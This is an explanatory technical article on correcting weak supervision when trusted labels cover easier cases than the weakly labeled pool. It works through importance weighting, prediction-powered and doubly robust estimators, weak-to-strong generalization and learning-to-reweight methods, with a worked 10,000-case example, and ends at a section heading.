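# When trusted labels and weak labels cover different cases: distribution mismatch in correcting weak supervision

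## What trusted subsets and weakly labeled pools are, and how they come to differ

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as photographs labeled with the animal's name or answers to mathematics problems marked right or wrong. Experts don't have time to label every example in a large dataset, so its builders get cheap labels for everything from a rule of thumb, a hurried annotator or a smaller model. They then pay for careful labels on a few cases and use those to find and fix mistakes in the rest. This works if the carefully labeled cases resemble the others, but often they don't, because people check the cases they are able to check, and those tend to be easier.

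A *weak label* is cheap but often wrong. A *trusted label*, or gold label, is one that users treat as correct because it is backed by an expert, a careful second check, a formal proof or a later outcome. The *pool* is the large dataset with weak labels. The *trusted subset* is the small set of cases that have both kinds of label.

In a typical case from *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), a web scraper labels images from their metadata, and experts annotate a small set by hand. Neither set is enough alone, according to *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019), because a model trained only on the small clean set overfits to it, and a large model trained on the noisy set can memorize the mistakes. So people combine the two. The 2018 paper does this by assuming that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the data in general, and most of what follows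 concerns cases where that assumption fails.

### What people do with a trusted subset

Each case in the pool has an input $X$, a true label $Y$ and a weak label $W$. $S$ is 1 if the case has a trusted label and 0 otherwise. We see $X$ and $W$ for every case, but $Y$ only where $S = 1$.

A *correction* is anything fitted where $S = 1$ and applied to the whole pool. The simplest is an error rate. If the weak and trusted labels disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, the estimated error rate for the pool is 8%. A *noise matrix* is more detailed. It lists the probability of each weak label given each true one, $P(W = j \mid Y = i)$, so it can show that annotators mislabel wolves as dogs more often than they mislabel dogs as wolves. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* estimates each row by averaging over the trusted inputs with true label $i$, so the row for wolves describes the wolves in the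 trusted subset. If those were all clear photographs taken in daylight, the row is a poor guide to how annotators label wolves photographed at dusk.

Relabeling replaces the weak labels. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision* (2017), a cleaning network learns from human-verified labels to predict the right label, and its output then supervises an image classifier on the full noisy set. The dataset, Open Images, had about 80 million annotations, more than 70% of them correct. Common classes tended to have better labels than rare ones, so no single error rate fitted every class.

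Filtering drops the cases whose weak labels look doubtful, while weighting keeps them but makes them count for less. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes an experiment with a checker whose approvals were right only 25 to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts as soft weights on votes improved training, but using them as a hard filter did harm.

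### Weak labels from the best supervisor available

Weak labels can arise even when the supervisor is careful, if the model being trained is more capable than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned about future models whose work humans cannot judge, such as a program with a million complicated lines. Nobody could run an experiment with such models in 2023, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

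1. Finetune a small pretrained model on true labels. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*. Let it label fresh examples; these are the weak labels.
2. Finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. Its accuracy, measured against true labels, is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Finetune the same large model on true labels instead. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

The summary measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

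$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 0 when the large model does no better than the small one, and 1 when it reaches the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

Any result above zero is called *weak-to-strong generalization*, and Burns and colleagues found it in almost every setting they tested. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's level. Adding a training term that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modeling, the task of predicting which of a chatbot's replies people prefer, the student typically recovered only about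 10%. Burns and colleagues explain the successes by proposing that a strong pretrained model already represents the task internally, so the labels only need to elicit that representation. Consistent with this, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did.

The setup is probably easier than real human supervision would be, and the same paper gives two reasons. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human errors very easily, whereas GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating GPT-2. The pretraining data also already contained examples of people doing these tasks well, and there will be no such examples for abilities beyond the human level.

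PGR has since come close to its maximum on at least one small test. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model improved by half a point, which is within noise.

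Computing PGR requires true labels for the test cases, including the hard ones. These are easy to get in a laboratory, but Burns and colleagues note that no such labels would exist for tasks humans cannot evaluate. They also mention a variant of their problem, *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the supervisor labels an easy subset reliably and leaves the hard cases unlabeled. This variant is closer to the situation of most people who have a trusted subset.

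### Why the checked cases are unlike the rest

The simplest reason trusted subsets differ from weakly labeled pools is that checkers leave out the cases they cannot settle. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that developers use to test frontier models, and critics had found many errors in it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify the whole set using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by internal reviewers. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and marked the other 689 uncertain, for example because experts could not resolve a disagreement or no one with the right specialty was available.

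Those 689 questions, about a quarter of the exam, come disproportionately from certain subjects. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers can establish what is correct, and generally marked questions with softer standards as uncertain. Among the questions that failed the first pass, reviewers accepted over 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but left roughly 67 to 77% undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities. Anyone who uses the 1,811 certified questions as a trusted subset therefore gets plenty of mathematics and few of the questions on which experts disagree. The team published the uncertain questions with a note of the expertise each one needs, so users can see what the trusted subset leaves out. If a builder deletes such questions instead, users can't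 tell what kinds of cases are missing.

Sometimes a study's purpose requires dropping questions. *FUSE* (2026), which tests a way of combining several verifiers, also used Humanity's Last Exam and dropped every question for which no sampled response was correct. This is reasonable when comparing methods for picking the best response, since no method can pick a correct response if none was sampled, but it also removes the hardest questions from the set.

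Reusing an old benchmark brings in the choices and mistakes of the people who built it. The physics study *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started from 228 questions in the same exam. Restricting to text left 178, because some of the models in the study could not take images. Keeping only questions with an exact answer to match left 144, and removing questions of factual recall left 99. Of the 90 used in the main work, 11 more were dropped during labeling, several of them because they were ill-posed. Close reading of the 99 also found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible, so the "trusted" labels needed checking too. Dropping the recall questions may well have made the set harder. Researchers therefore need to check in each case which way a trusted subset skews, though the common worry is that it skews easy.

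*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models judge answers against a reference, favors checkable formats. It draws on 41 existing sources but excludes proofs and open-ended questions, which have no short reference answer. It also pairs each question with one right and one wrong response, a ratio that real pools may not share. For a companion set, the team selected 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two, and only 291 were correct. GPT-4o judged 93.15% of the responses in the main set correctly and 72.60% of those in the companion set.

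A trusted subset can also go out of date while its questions stay the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, whose wrong answers came with consistent reasoning. A trusted subset of verdicts on an older model's answers would greatly overstate how well such a judge does on a newer model's answers.

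In the notation above, these habits produce four situations.

- **Different input mix (covariate shift):** $P(X \mid S = 1)$ differs from $P(X)$, while the labels behave the same way once the input is known.
- **Different class mix (label shift):** $P(Y \mid S = 1)$ differs from $P(Y)$, while the inputs within each class look the same.
- **Selection on something unrecorded (missing not at random):** whether a case got a trusted label depends on something outside $X$ that is also related to $Y$ or to the errors in $W$.
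- **No trusted labels in a region (no overlap):** for some inputs in the pool, $P(S = 1 \mid X) = 0$.

One dataset can have all of these problems. A benchmark that balances right and wrong answers changes the class mix, and if it also leaves out proofs, it has no overlap with the proofs in any pool that contains them. If an annotator also skips questions that seem unclear and doesn't record why, the selection depends on an unrecorded factor.

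### A pool of 10,000 cases

For example, a pool might contain 10,000 cases, 70% easy and 30% hard. Weak labels are right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The owner buys 1,000 trusted labels and, for reasons like those above, 950 of them are for easy cases.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the pool | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Weak labels that are right | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
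| Wrong weak labels in the pool | 350 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| Trusted labels | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong weak labels among these (expected) | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 |

The owner compares the two labels on the 1,000 checked cases and expects to find 67.5 disagreements, which gives an accuracy of 93.25%. The true figure is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 84.5\%$. The difference has a simple form:

$$(0.95 - 0.70) \times (0.95 - 0.60) = 0.0875$$

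The first factor is how far the trusted subset over-represents easy cases, and the second is how much better the weak labels are on easy cases than on hard ones. If either were zero, the estimate would be right.

Adding more labels in the same proportions does not correct the estimate. With 1,000 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.7% to 94.8%, which already excludes the true value, and more labels would only narrow it around the wrong number. The trusted subset also misrepresents the kinds of mistakes in the pool. About 70% of the subset's errors are on easy cases, whereas 77% of the pool's errors are on hard ones. Someone who reads the disagreements to write better labeling instructions will therefore mostly be addressing the kind of error that is less common in the pool.

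A 35-point gap between easy and hard problems is large but plausible. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a range of models solved each problem, which is one of several possible definitions, and found that judges recognized correct answers less reliably as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from the same work showing that 0.6% of correct answers were wrongly rejected on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Most models showed no such trend in catching wrong answers, so the gap in a real pool depends partly on what share of the answers to its hard problems are correct.

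### Whether the labels are fit for training

Suppose the weak labels mark a model's answers as right or wrong, and the owner wants to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Whether this improves the model depends on how accurate the labels are. Yan and colleagues trained a small model with each of five judges and found that the good judges improved it, while weak ones could leave it worse than before. Gupta and Joshi use this experiment to set a rough accuracy threshold, reporting that judges at or below 81% did harm and those at or above 92% helped.

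An owner who believes 93.25% goes ahead. At 84.5% the experiment gives no answer, because 81% and 92% are just the benchmark scores of two of the judges, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and none of the five scored in between. (Those scores also come from a curated set, not from the answers the judges graded during training, so the bar has the same weakness as the estimate.)

Other evidence suggests that errors do less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped rewards at random, for whole groups of answers at a time. With 5 to 20% flipped, the trained model stayed within one point of the clean baseline; at 30%, it lost two points. By that standard, an error rate of 15.5% also looks harmless, and the owner's mistake would seem not to matter.

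But those flips were random, while the errors in the example are concentrated in the hard cases. Gupta and Joshi give the fraction of the training signal that survives as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the rate at which wrong answers are rewarded and $\rho^-$ is the rate at which right answers are not. One theoretical analysis in the survey predicts that learning speed is proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ reaches zero. If errors are equally common in both directions, the trusted subset gives $J = 0.865$. The pool's true value is 0.69, a weighted average of 0.90 on easy cases and 0.20 on hard ones. On the 3,000 hard cases, the model would learn at about a fifth of the rate it would with error-free verdicts, because the verdicts there are only ten percentage points more accurate than a coin toss.

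So it is probably better to train on the easy cases and hold the hard ones back for more checking. The trusted subset already contains enough data to show this, because a separate tally of its 50 hard cases would reveal that about 20 have a wrong weak label. The owner could also use that tally to reweight the trusted subset to match the pool and get the overall figure right. Both steps require a record of which cases were hard.

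## Weighting trusted labels to match the pool

The owner of the 10,000 cases overestimated the weak labels' accuracy because easy cases filled 95% of the trusted subset but only 70% of the pool. One repair is to count each trusted case by its *importance weight*, which is how much more common that kind of case is in the pool than in the trusted subset. An easy case gets 0.70/0.95, or 0.737, and a hard case gets 0.30/0.05, or 6. The weighted accuracy is

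$$\frac{950 \times 0.737 \times 0.95 + 50 \times 6 \times 0.60}{1{,}000} = 84.5\%,$$

which is the true figure.

### The identity behind the weights

The same calculation works for any quantity that has an average over the pool. Let $g$ be its value for one case, for example 1 if the weak label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r(x) = P(x)/P(x \mid S=1)$ be the importance weight for input $x$. Then

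$$\begin{aligned}
E[\,r(X)\,g \mid S=1\,] &= \sum_x P(x \mid S=1)\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x \mid S=1)}\,E[g \mid x, S=1] \\
&= \sum_x P(x)\,E[g \mid x, S=1] \\
&= \sum_x P(x)\,E[g \mid x] = E[g].
\end{aligned}$$

$P(x \mid S=1)$ cancels between the first line and the second. This requires overlap, because no weight can make up for a kind of case that nobody checked. The third line uses the covariate shift assumption to replace the average among checked cases with the average among all cases that have the same input. If checkers skipped the most confusing of the hard cases, this step is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the weights. The weights also have to be correct.

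The owner can loosen the covariate shift assumption a little by treating $W$ as one of the recorded features, since every case has a weak label. Checkers may then favor cases with a particular weak label without biasing the estimate, as long as the weights account for $W$.

By Bayes' rule, $r(x)$ also equals $P(S=1)/P(S=1 \mid x)$, so weighting a case by $r(x)$ amounts to dividing by its chance of being checked. In the example, checkers labeled 50 of 3,000 hard cases, so each labeled hard case stands for 60, while each labeled easy case stands for about 7.4. Horvitz and Thompson published this correction in 1952 for surveys whose designers know each unit's chance of selection. Shimodaira applied it to prediction in 2000 by weighting the log-likelihood, the quantity maximized when fitting a statistical model. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*,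 credit Shimodaira's paper with formulating covariate shift.

### Estimating the weights

When difficulty is the only feature, the owner can compute the weights by counting cases. Counting fails for text or images because almost every input is unique. But under covariate shift the weights depend only on the inputs, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes, so the owner can learn them from the whole pool without more labels.

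The usual way is to train a classifier to tell trusted cases from pool cases. If $\eta(x)$ is its probability that an input came from the pool, *KMM-CP* (2026) gives the conversion, which in this notation is

$$r(x) = \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)},$$

where $n$ is the number of trusted cases and $N$ the number of pool cases. The 1,000 trusted cases belong to the pool too, so they enter the training data on both sides. Among hard cases the classifier sees 3,000 from the pool and 50 from the trusted subset. The odds are 60 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives the weight of 6 again.

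This conversion is very sensitive to small errors in the probability when $\eta$ is near 1. The correct probability for a hard case is 0.984, but a classifier that outputs 0.97 gives a weight of 3.2, and one that outputs 0.99 gives 9.9. Both classifiers would look excellent by most measures, so the classifier needs to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. *KMM-CP* warns about this sensitivity and instead uses *kernel mean matching*, which skips the probabilities and searches directly for weights that make the trusted subset's average features equal the pool's. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, extends the matching from a few averages to a very large family of them. Kimura and Hino point out that matching only a few averages can give the wrong weights however much data there is.

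It also helps to leave features that are irrelevant to the labels out of the weighting. If trusted cases are shorter than pool cases but length is unrelated to the labels, weighting by length only adds noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for prediction. Weighting in a learned representation can give a lower expected error on the target data than weighting on the raw input, provided the representation keeps everything in the input that bears on the label and the sample is large enough. An owner who wants the weak labels' error rate would need a representation that also keeps whatever predicts the weak labels' mistakes.

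### What large weights cost

Weighting removes the bias in the example, but it makes the estimate much less precise. A common summary is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum r_i\right)^2}{\sum r_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{950 \times 0.737^2 + 50 \times 6^2} \approx 432.$$

The weights are squared in the denominator, so the 50 hard cases contribute 1,800 of its 2,316 total. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri proved in 2010 that guarantees for models trained with importance weights depend on the same quantity, the average squared weight.

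Even 432 is optimistic here. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 \times \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{950} + 0.3^2 \times \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points},$$

against 1.1 points for 1,000 labels on randomly chosen cases. A random sample of only 287 would do as well. The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ ignores how variable the outcomes are, and the weak labels are least predictable on exactly the cases with large weights. About 95% of the variance comes from the 50 hard labels, so another thousand easy ones would be nearly worthless. With only 10 hard labels, each would weigh 30 and the standard error would be 4.7 points.

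The owner should still prefer the weighted estimate, because the unweighted one is wrong by 8.75 points, even though its standard error is only 0.8 points.

Several methods give up some of the correction to get a steadier estimate. Clipping caps the weights. If the owner caps them at 3 and divides by the new total, the estimate is 88.8%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This is a bad trade, because it lowers the standard error by only 0.7 points and leaves the estimate off by 4.3 points. Damping raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an idea Kimura and Hino trace to Shimodaira. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives an estimate of 90.4%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance.

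Clipping makes more sense when only a few unusual cases have large weights. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that if very large weights are rare enough, a cap that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the sample size $N$ discards an average weight of at most $N^{-3}$. For 1,000 cases that cap is above 9.7, so it would not change the weight of 6. In the running example, the cases with large weights represent 30% of the pool, so clipping reduces the influence of the cases the owner was trying to restore. Much of the theory assumes that weights are bounded or exactly known, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), so it offers less help when weights have no upper limit.

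### Adding the weak labels back in

So far the 9,000 unchecked cases have supplied only their inputs. They also have weak labels, and *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of them. It averages the weak labels over the pool and then adds the average error measured on trusted cases. With importance weights, the estimate of the average true label is

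$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pool}} W_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{trusted}} r(X_i)\,(Y_i - W_i).$$

For example, suppose the labels mark answers as right (1) or wrong (0), and the owner wants the share of right answers in the pool. The weak labels mark 66% of easy answers and 46% of hard ones as right, or 60% overall. Their mistakes cancel out on easy cases. On hard cases, they mark a wrong answer as right in 30% of cases and a right answer as wrong in 10%, so their average there is 20 points too high. The true share of right answers is 66% on easy cases and 26% on hard ones, or 54% overall.

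| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels, unweighted | 64% | 1.5 |
| Weak labels on the whole pool | 60% | 0 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 59% | 0.8 |
| Trusted labels, weighted | 54% | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 54% | 2.6 |
| The same, with the weak labels' influence tuned | 54% | 2.0 |
| Doubly robust, with the best prediction of each label | 54% | 1.9 |

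Prediction-powered inference without weights gives 59%, because it measures the weak labels' error mostly on easy cases, where the net error is zero. With weights it is right on average, but noisier than an estimate that ignores the weak labels, because the weak labels on hard cases are so poor that $Y - W$ varies more than $Y$ does.

In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) deal with this by multiplying the weak labels' contribution by a factor estimated from the data. The best factor in the example is about 0.31. They prove that, with the best factor, the variance in large samples is never higher than that of the weighted trusted labels alone, however bad the predictions are. The guarantee assumes covariate shift and overlap. It also holds when the owner has to estimate the chance of being labeled,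 if the model of that chance is correctly specified.

In their simulations under covariate shift, with 50,000 cases each, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But every case had at least a one-in-five chance of being labeled. A hard case in the running example has a one-in-60 chance, so those simulations are a milder test.

Zou and colleagues also distinguish the average over all cases from the average over the unlabeled ones, which needs different weights. An owner who plans to replace weak labels with trusted ones wherever possible needs the second average to know how accurate the remaining weak labels are. Weak labels are right on 84.5% of the whole pool but on 83.5% of the 9,000 unchecked cases, because the cases that were checked were mostly easy.

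The weak labels don't help estimate one quantity, their own accuracy, which this example began with. Zou and colleagues show that a model's predictions cannot sharpen the estimate of its own mean squared error, because a model compared with itself shows no error on any case. For right-or-wrong labels, mean squared error is the error rate, so the 2.1-point standard error on the weak labels' accuracy stays as it is unless the owner has another predictor of where the mistakes are. True and false positive rates don't have this problem.

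*Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers the case where the trusted labels come from the right population but the extra predictions come from elsewhere. It applies importance weights to the predictions and leaves the trusted cases unweighted.

### Doubly robust estimators

The owner can improve the estimate by replacing the raw weak label with the output of a fitted model $m(X, W)$ that predicts the true label from the features and the weak label. The new estimate is the average of $m$ over the pool plus the weighted average of $Y - m$ on the trusted cases. In the example, $m$ would rely heavily on the weak label for easy cases and hardly at all for hard ones. This lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.9. The gain is small because only the 50 trusted labels provide much information about the hard cases.

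The better reason to use this estimator is that it tolerates mistakes. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, write the bias as an average of two errors multiplied together, which in this notation is

$$E\big[(r - \hat r)(\hat m - m) \mid S=1\big],$$

where hats mark the fitted versions. If either the weights or the prediction model is exactly right, the bias is zero, and for this reason statisticians call the estimator *doubly robust*. If both are slightly off, the product is smaller than either error alone would suggest. Suppose the owner uses a weight of 5 for hard cases instead of 6, and a prediction model that puts the share of right answers among them at 36% instead of 26%. The prediction model alone gives 57% for the pool, and the weights alone give 52.7%. The doubly robust estimate is 54.5%, half a point from the truth.

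However, both parts assume covariate shift. If a hidden reason affected which cases were checked, it biases both the weights and the prediction model, and the product of their errors gives no protection.

### Two applications from 2026

Trusted labels often come from a different dataset altogether, such as last year's pool, and cover only part of that. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, work out this double mismatch for hospitals. A model trained at one hospital (the source) is about to go into use at another (the target), and the source has outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a patient, $D$ be 1 if the outcome is on record, and $\pi(X)$ be the chance of that given the patient's features. Their identification formula for the model's average loss at the target hospital is

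$$\psi = E_{\text{target}}[\mu(X)] = E_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(X)}{p_{\text{source}}(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right],$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the average loss among tested source patients with features $X$. The weight is a product of two ratios, one for each mismatch. If last year's pool were 15% hard, this year's 30% and the trusted subset 5%, the hard cases would need a factor of 2 for the change of year and 3 for the checkers' choices, which again makes 6. The formula holds under four assumptions:

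- Among source patients with the same recorded features, those with and without a test have the same outcomes on average.
- Outcomes depend on the features in the same way at both hospitals.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common at the target as at the source.

No data of this kind can test the first two.

Ulichney and Coston build a doubly robust estimator from the formula, fitting the helper models on one part of the data and evaluating on another. They tested it on records from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. One experiment used real patients with simulated outcomes, so the true answer was known. Older patients had higher risk and were less likely to have an outcome on record. At three target hospitals with unusual patient populations, the new estimator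 had the least bias. An estimator that corrected only for the difference between hospitals got worse as the selection of which patients had recorded outcomes got stronger. One that corrected only for this selection did well when the hospitals were alike and badly otherwise. Multiplying the two estimated weights without the doubly robust correction also gave clearly biased estimates. The new estimator's advantage in total error was less consistent. One of the simpler methods did about as well at two of the hospitals, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank them.

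They then used real laboratory results, such as a blood marker of heart strain, where doctors had decided whom to test. For that marker, correcting only for selection gave a much lower error estimate at two hospitals than the full method. Nobody knows which estimate is right, because the untested patients have no results. In simulations that broke the assumptions one at a time, every estimator was biased when a hidden factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when the way outcomes depend on features changed. The doubly robust estimator performed well with scarce labels and large differences between populations.

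Shi and colleagues study a model trained on weak labels when the weak labels, the trusted labels and the target cases come from three different populations. They weight each labeled source separately. They use the trusted labels to correct the estimate of how true labels depend on the inputs, and the weak labels to correct for error in the trained model. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the truth 93 to 96% of the time with both corrections, but only 10 to 30% of the time without either.

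Their tests on real data gave mixed results. One test used Census Bureau records, with 447 trusted labels for whether a person earned over \$50,000 and 552 weak labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The uncorrected estimate was 0.707, the trusted-label correction raised it to 0.838, and both corrections together gave 0.866. With the hidden labels revealed, the AUC was 0.855, so most of the improvement came from the trusted-label correction.

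In the other test, Shi and colleagues trained a model on AI judges' verdicts about chatbot replies and estimated how well it would predict human preferences revealed later. The full method's estimate was 0.848, with an interval from 0.814 to 0.881, and the figure measured on the revealed preferences was about 0.81. They treat this as support for the method because the measured figure is for the particular model they trained, while the estimate is for an idealized version of it. That could explain the gap, but the uncorrected estimate of about 0.80 was closer to the measured figure.

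### Weights in training

Besides using weights to estimate a number, as above, people put them in the loss function when they train a model, hoping that it will learn more from the underrepresented cases. This works for simple models. For example, a straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits best. But Shimodaira showed that if the model can represent the true relationship exactly, unweighted fitting is already the best choice in large samples.

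A large neural network usually has more parameters than training examples and can fit every label, so it doesn't have to trade off one example against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions a lot early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights classified about the same share of test images as dogs. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Unlike giving examples of one class less weight, removing them did change the predictions.

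After the network has fitted every label, it can keep lowering cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, by becoming more confident. In linear models, this pushes the boundary between classes toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 6 is like adding five copies of it, and copies don't change which examples are nearest. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear models on separable data, the weights affect how fast training approaches this boundary but not where it ends up. When no boundary separates the classes, the weights do affect the final result.

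Later work disagreed on how general the problem is. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed it to the loss function. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as confidence grows, so they replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the confidence. Weights then had a lasting effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with weighted cross-entropy. In the theoretical case they analyzed, the best weights were close to the cube of the usual importance weights, so the usual weights may not be the best choice even with a loss that makes weighting effective.

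Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that with squared loss, very wide networks end up close to the unweighted result even if the weights change during training, as in methods that keep raising the weight of examples the model gets wrong. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its own training data. They too suggest new loss functions as one possible solution.

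These results describe training that continues long after the model has fitted its data, but people often stop sooner. Byrd and Lipton also finetuned BERT, a language model, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people normally finetune it for three or four. Weights probably do matter in such short runs, but their effect then depends on when training stops, which the importance-weighting identity doesn't account for.

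So if the owner trains a relabeling model on the 1,000 trusted cases, giving the hard ones a weight of 6 may change little. The owner still needs the weights to measure how well that model would do on the pool, using trusted cases held out from training. The weights can also help the owner choose between models. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Kimura and Hino describe, repeatedly holds out some of the labeled cases and weights the errors on them to match the target. But with only 50 hard cases to divide between training and testing, the comparison will be noisy.

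## Using the trusted set as the target for reweighting the pool

The importance weights above make the trusted subset resemble the pool. Another family of methods instead weights the pool so that a model trained on it does well on the trusted subset. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as reweighting with a small clean set, but they treat hard cases in opposite ways.

When the trusted subset is the *target*, the pool is reweighted to match a set that is only 5% hard. Each hard case in the pool gets a weight of 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so the pool's 3,000 hard cases count for as much as 500 unweighted ones. When the trusted subset is instead treated as a *sample* of the pool, each trusted hard case gets a weight of 6.

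Only using the trusted subset as the target for reweighting assumes that it already represents the cases its owner cares about. Sometimes it does. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car developer who wants a model to recognize emergency vehicles reliably, although they are rare in the training data, and who may build a balanced trusted set for that purpose. They argue that correcting a biased training set is an ill-defined problem until someone specifies an unbiased test set. But a trusted subset made up of easy cases only because they took less work to check does not specify well what its owner wants.

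### Learning to reweight

Before 2018, most weighting schemes looked at each example's training loss, and Ren and colleagues pointed out that they gave contradictory advice. A large loss may mean that the label is wrong, in which case the example should count for less, or that the example belongs to a rare class, in which case it should count for more. They proposed letting a small clean set decide. The best weights $w$ are those that minimize the loss on the $n$ trusted cases after training on the weighted pool:

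$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{trusted}} \ell_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in \text{pool}} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

This is a *bilevel* problem, because each choice of weights requires training a model to see how good it is. Ren and colleagues approximate it at every training step:

1. Take a batch of pool cases and a trial step in which case $i$ has a weight $\epsilon_i$, starting from zero.
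2. Work out how the loss on the trusted cases would change if each $\epsilon_i$ went up slightly.
3. Give a case weight in proportion to how much it would lower that loss, or no weight if it would raise it. Scale the weights to sum to one.
4. Take the real training step with these weights.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on pool case $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average gradient on the trusted cases, the chain rule reduces steps 2 and 3 to

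$$w_i \propto \max(0,\; \bar g \cdot g_i).$$

A pool case gains weight when learning from it moves the model in a direction that also helps on the trusted cases. The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues tested this reweighting on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, reweighting with 1,000 clean images raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. But random weights reached 86.1% without any clean images, so most of the gain probably came from the regularizing effect of varying the weights. The clean images mattered more when all the flipped labels went to a single class. Random weights then gave 69.5%, while the learned weights gave 86.7% with only ten clean images per class. Finetuning an ordinary model on the same clean images, with early stopping, came close at 85.2%.

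When no labels were wrong, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to bias in the small trusted set, which is only a subsample of the training data. A trusted set skewed by how people chose it could hurt performance more.

### Meta-Weight-Net and dynamic importance weighting

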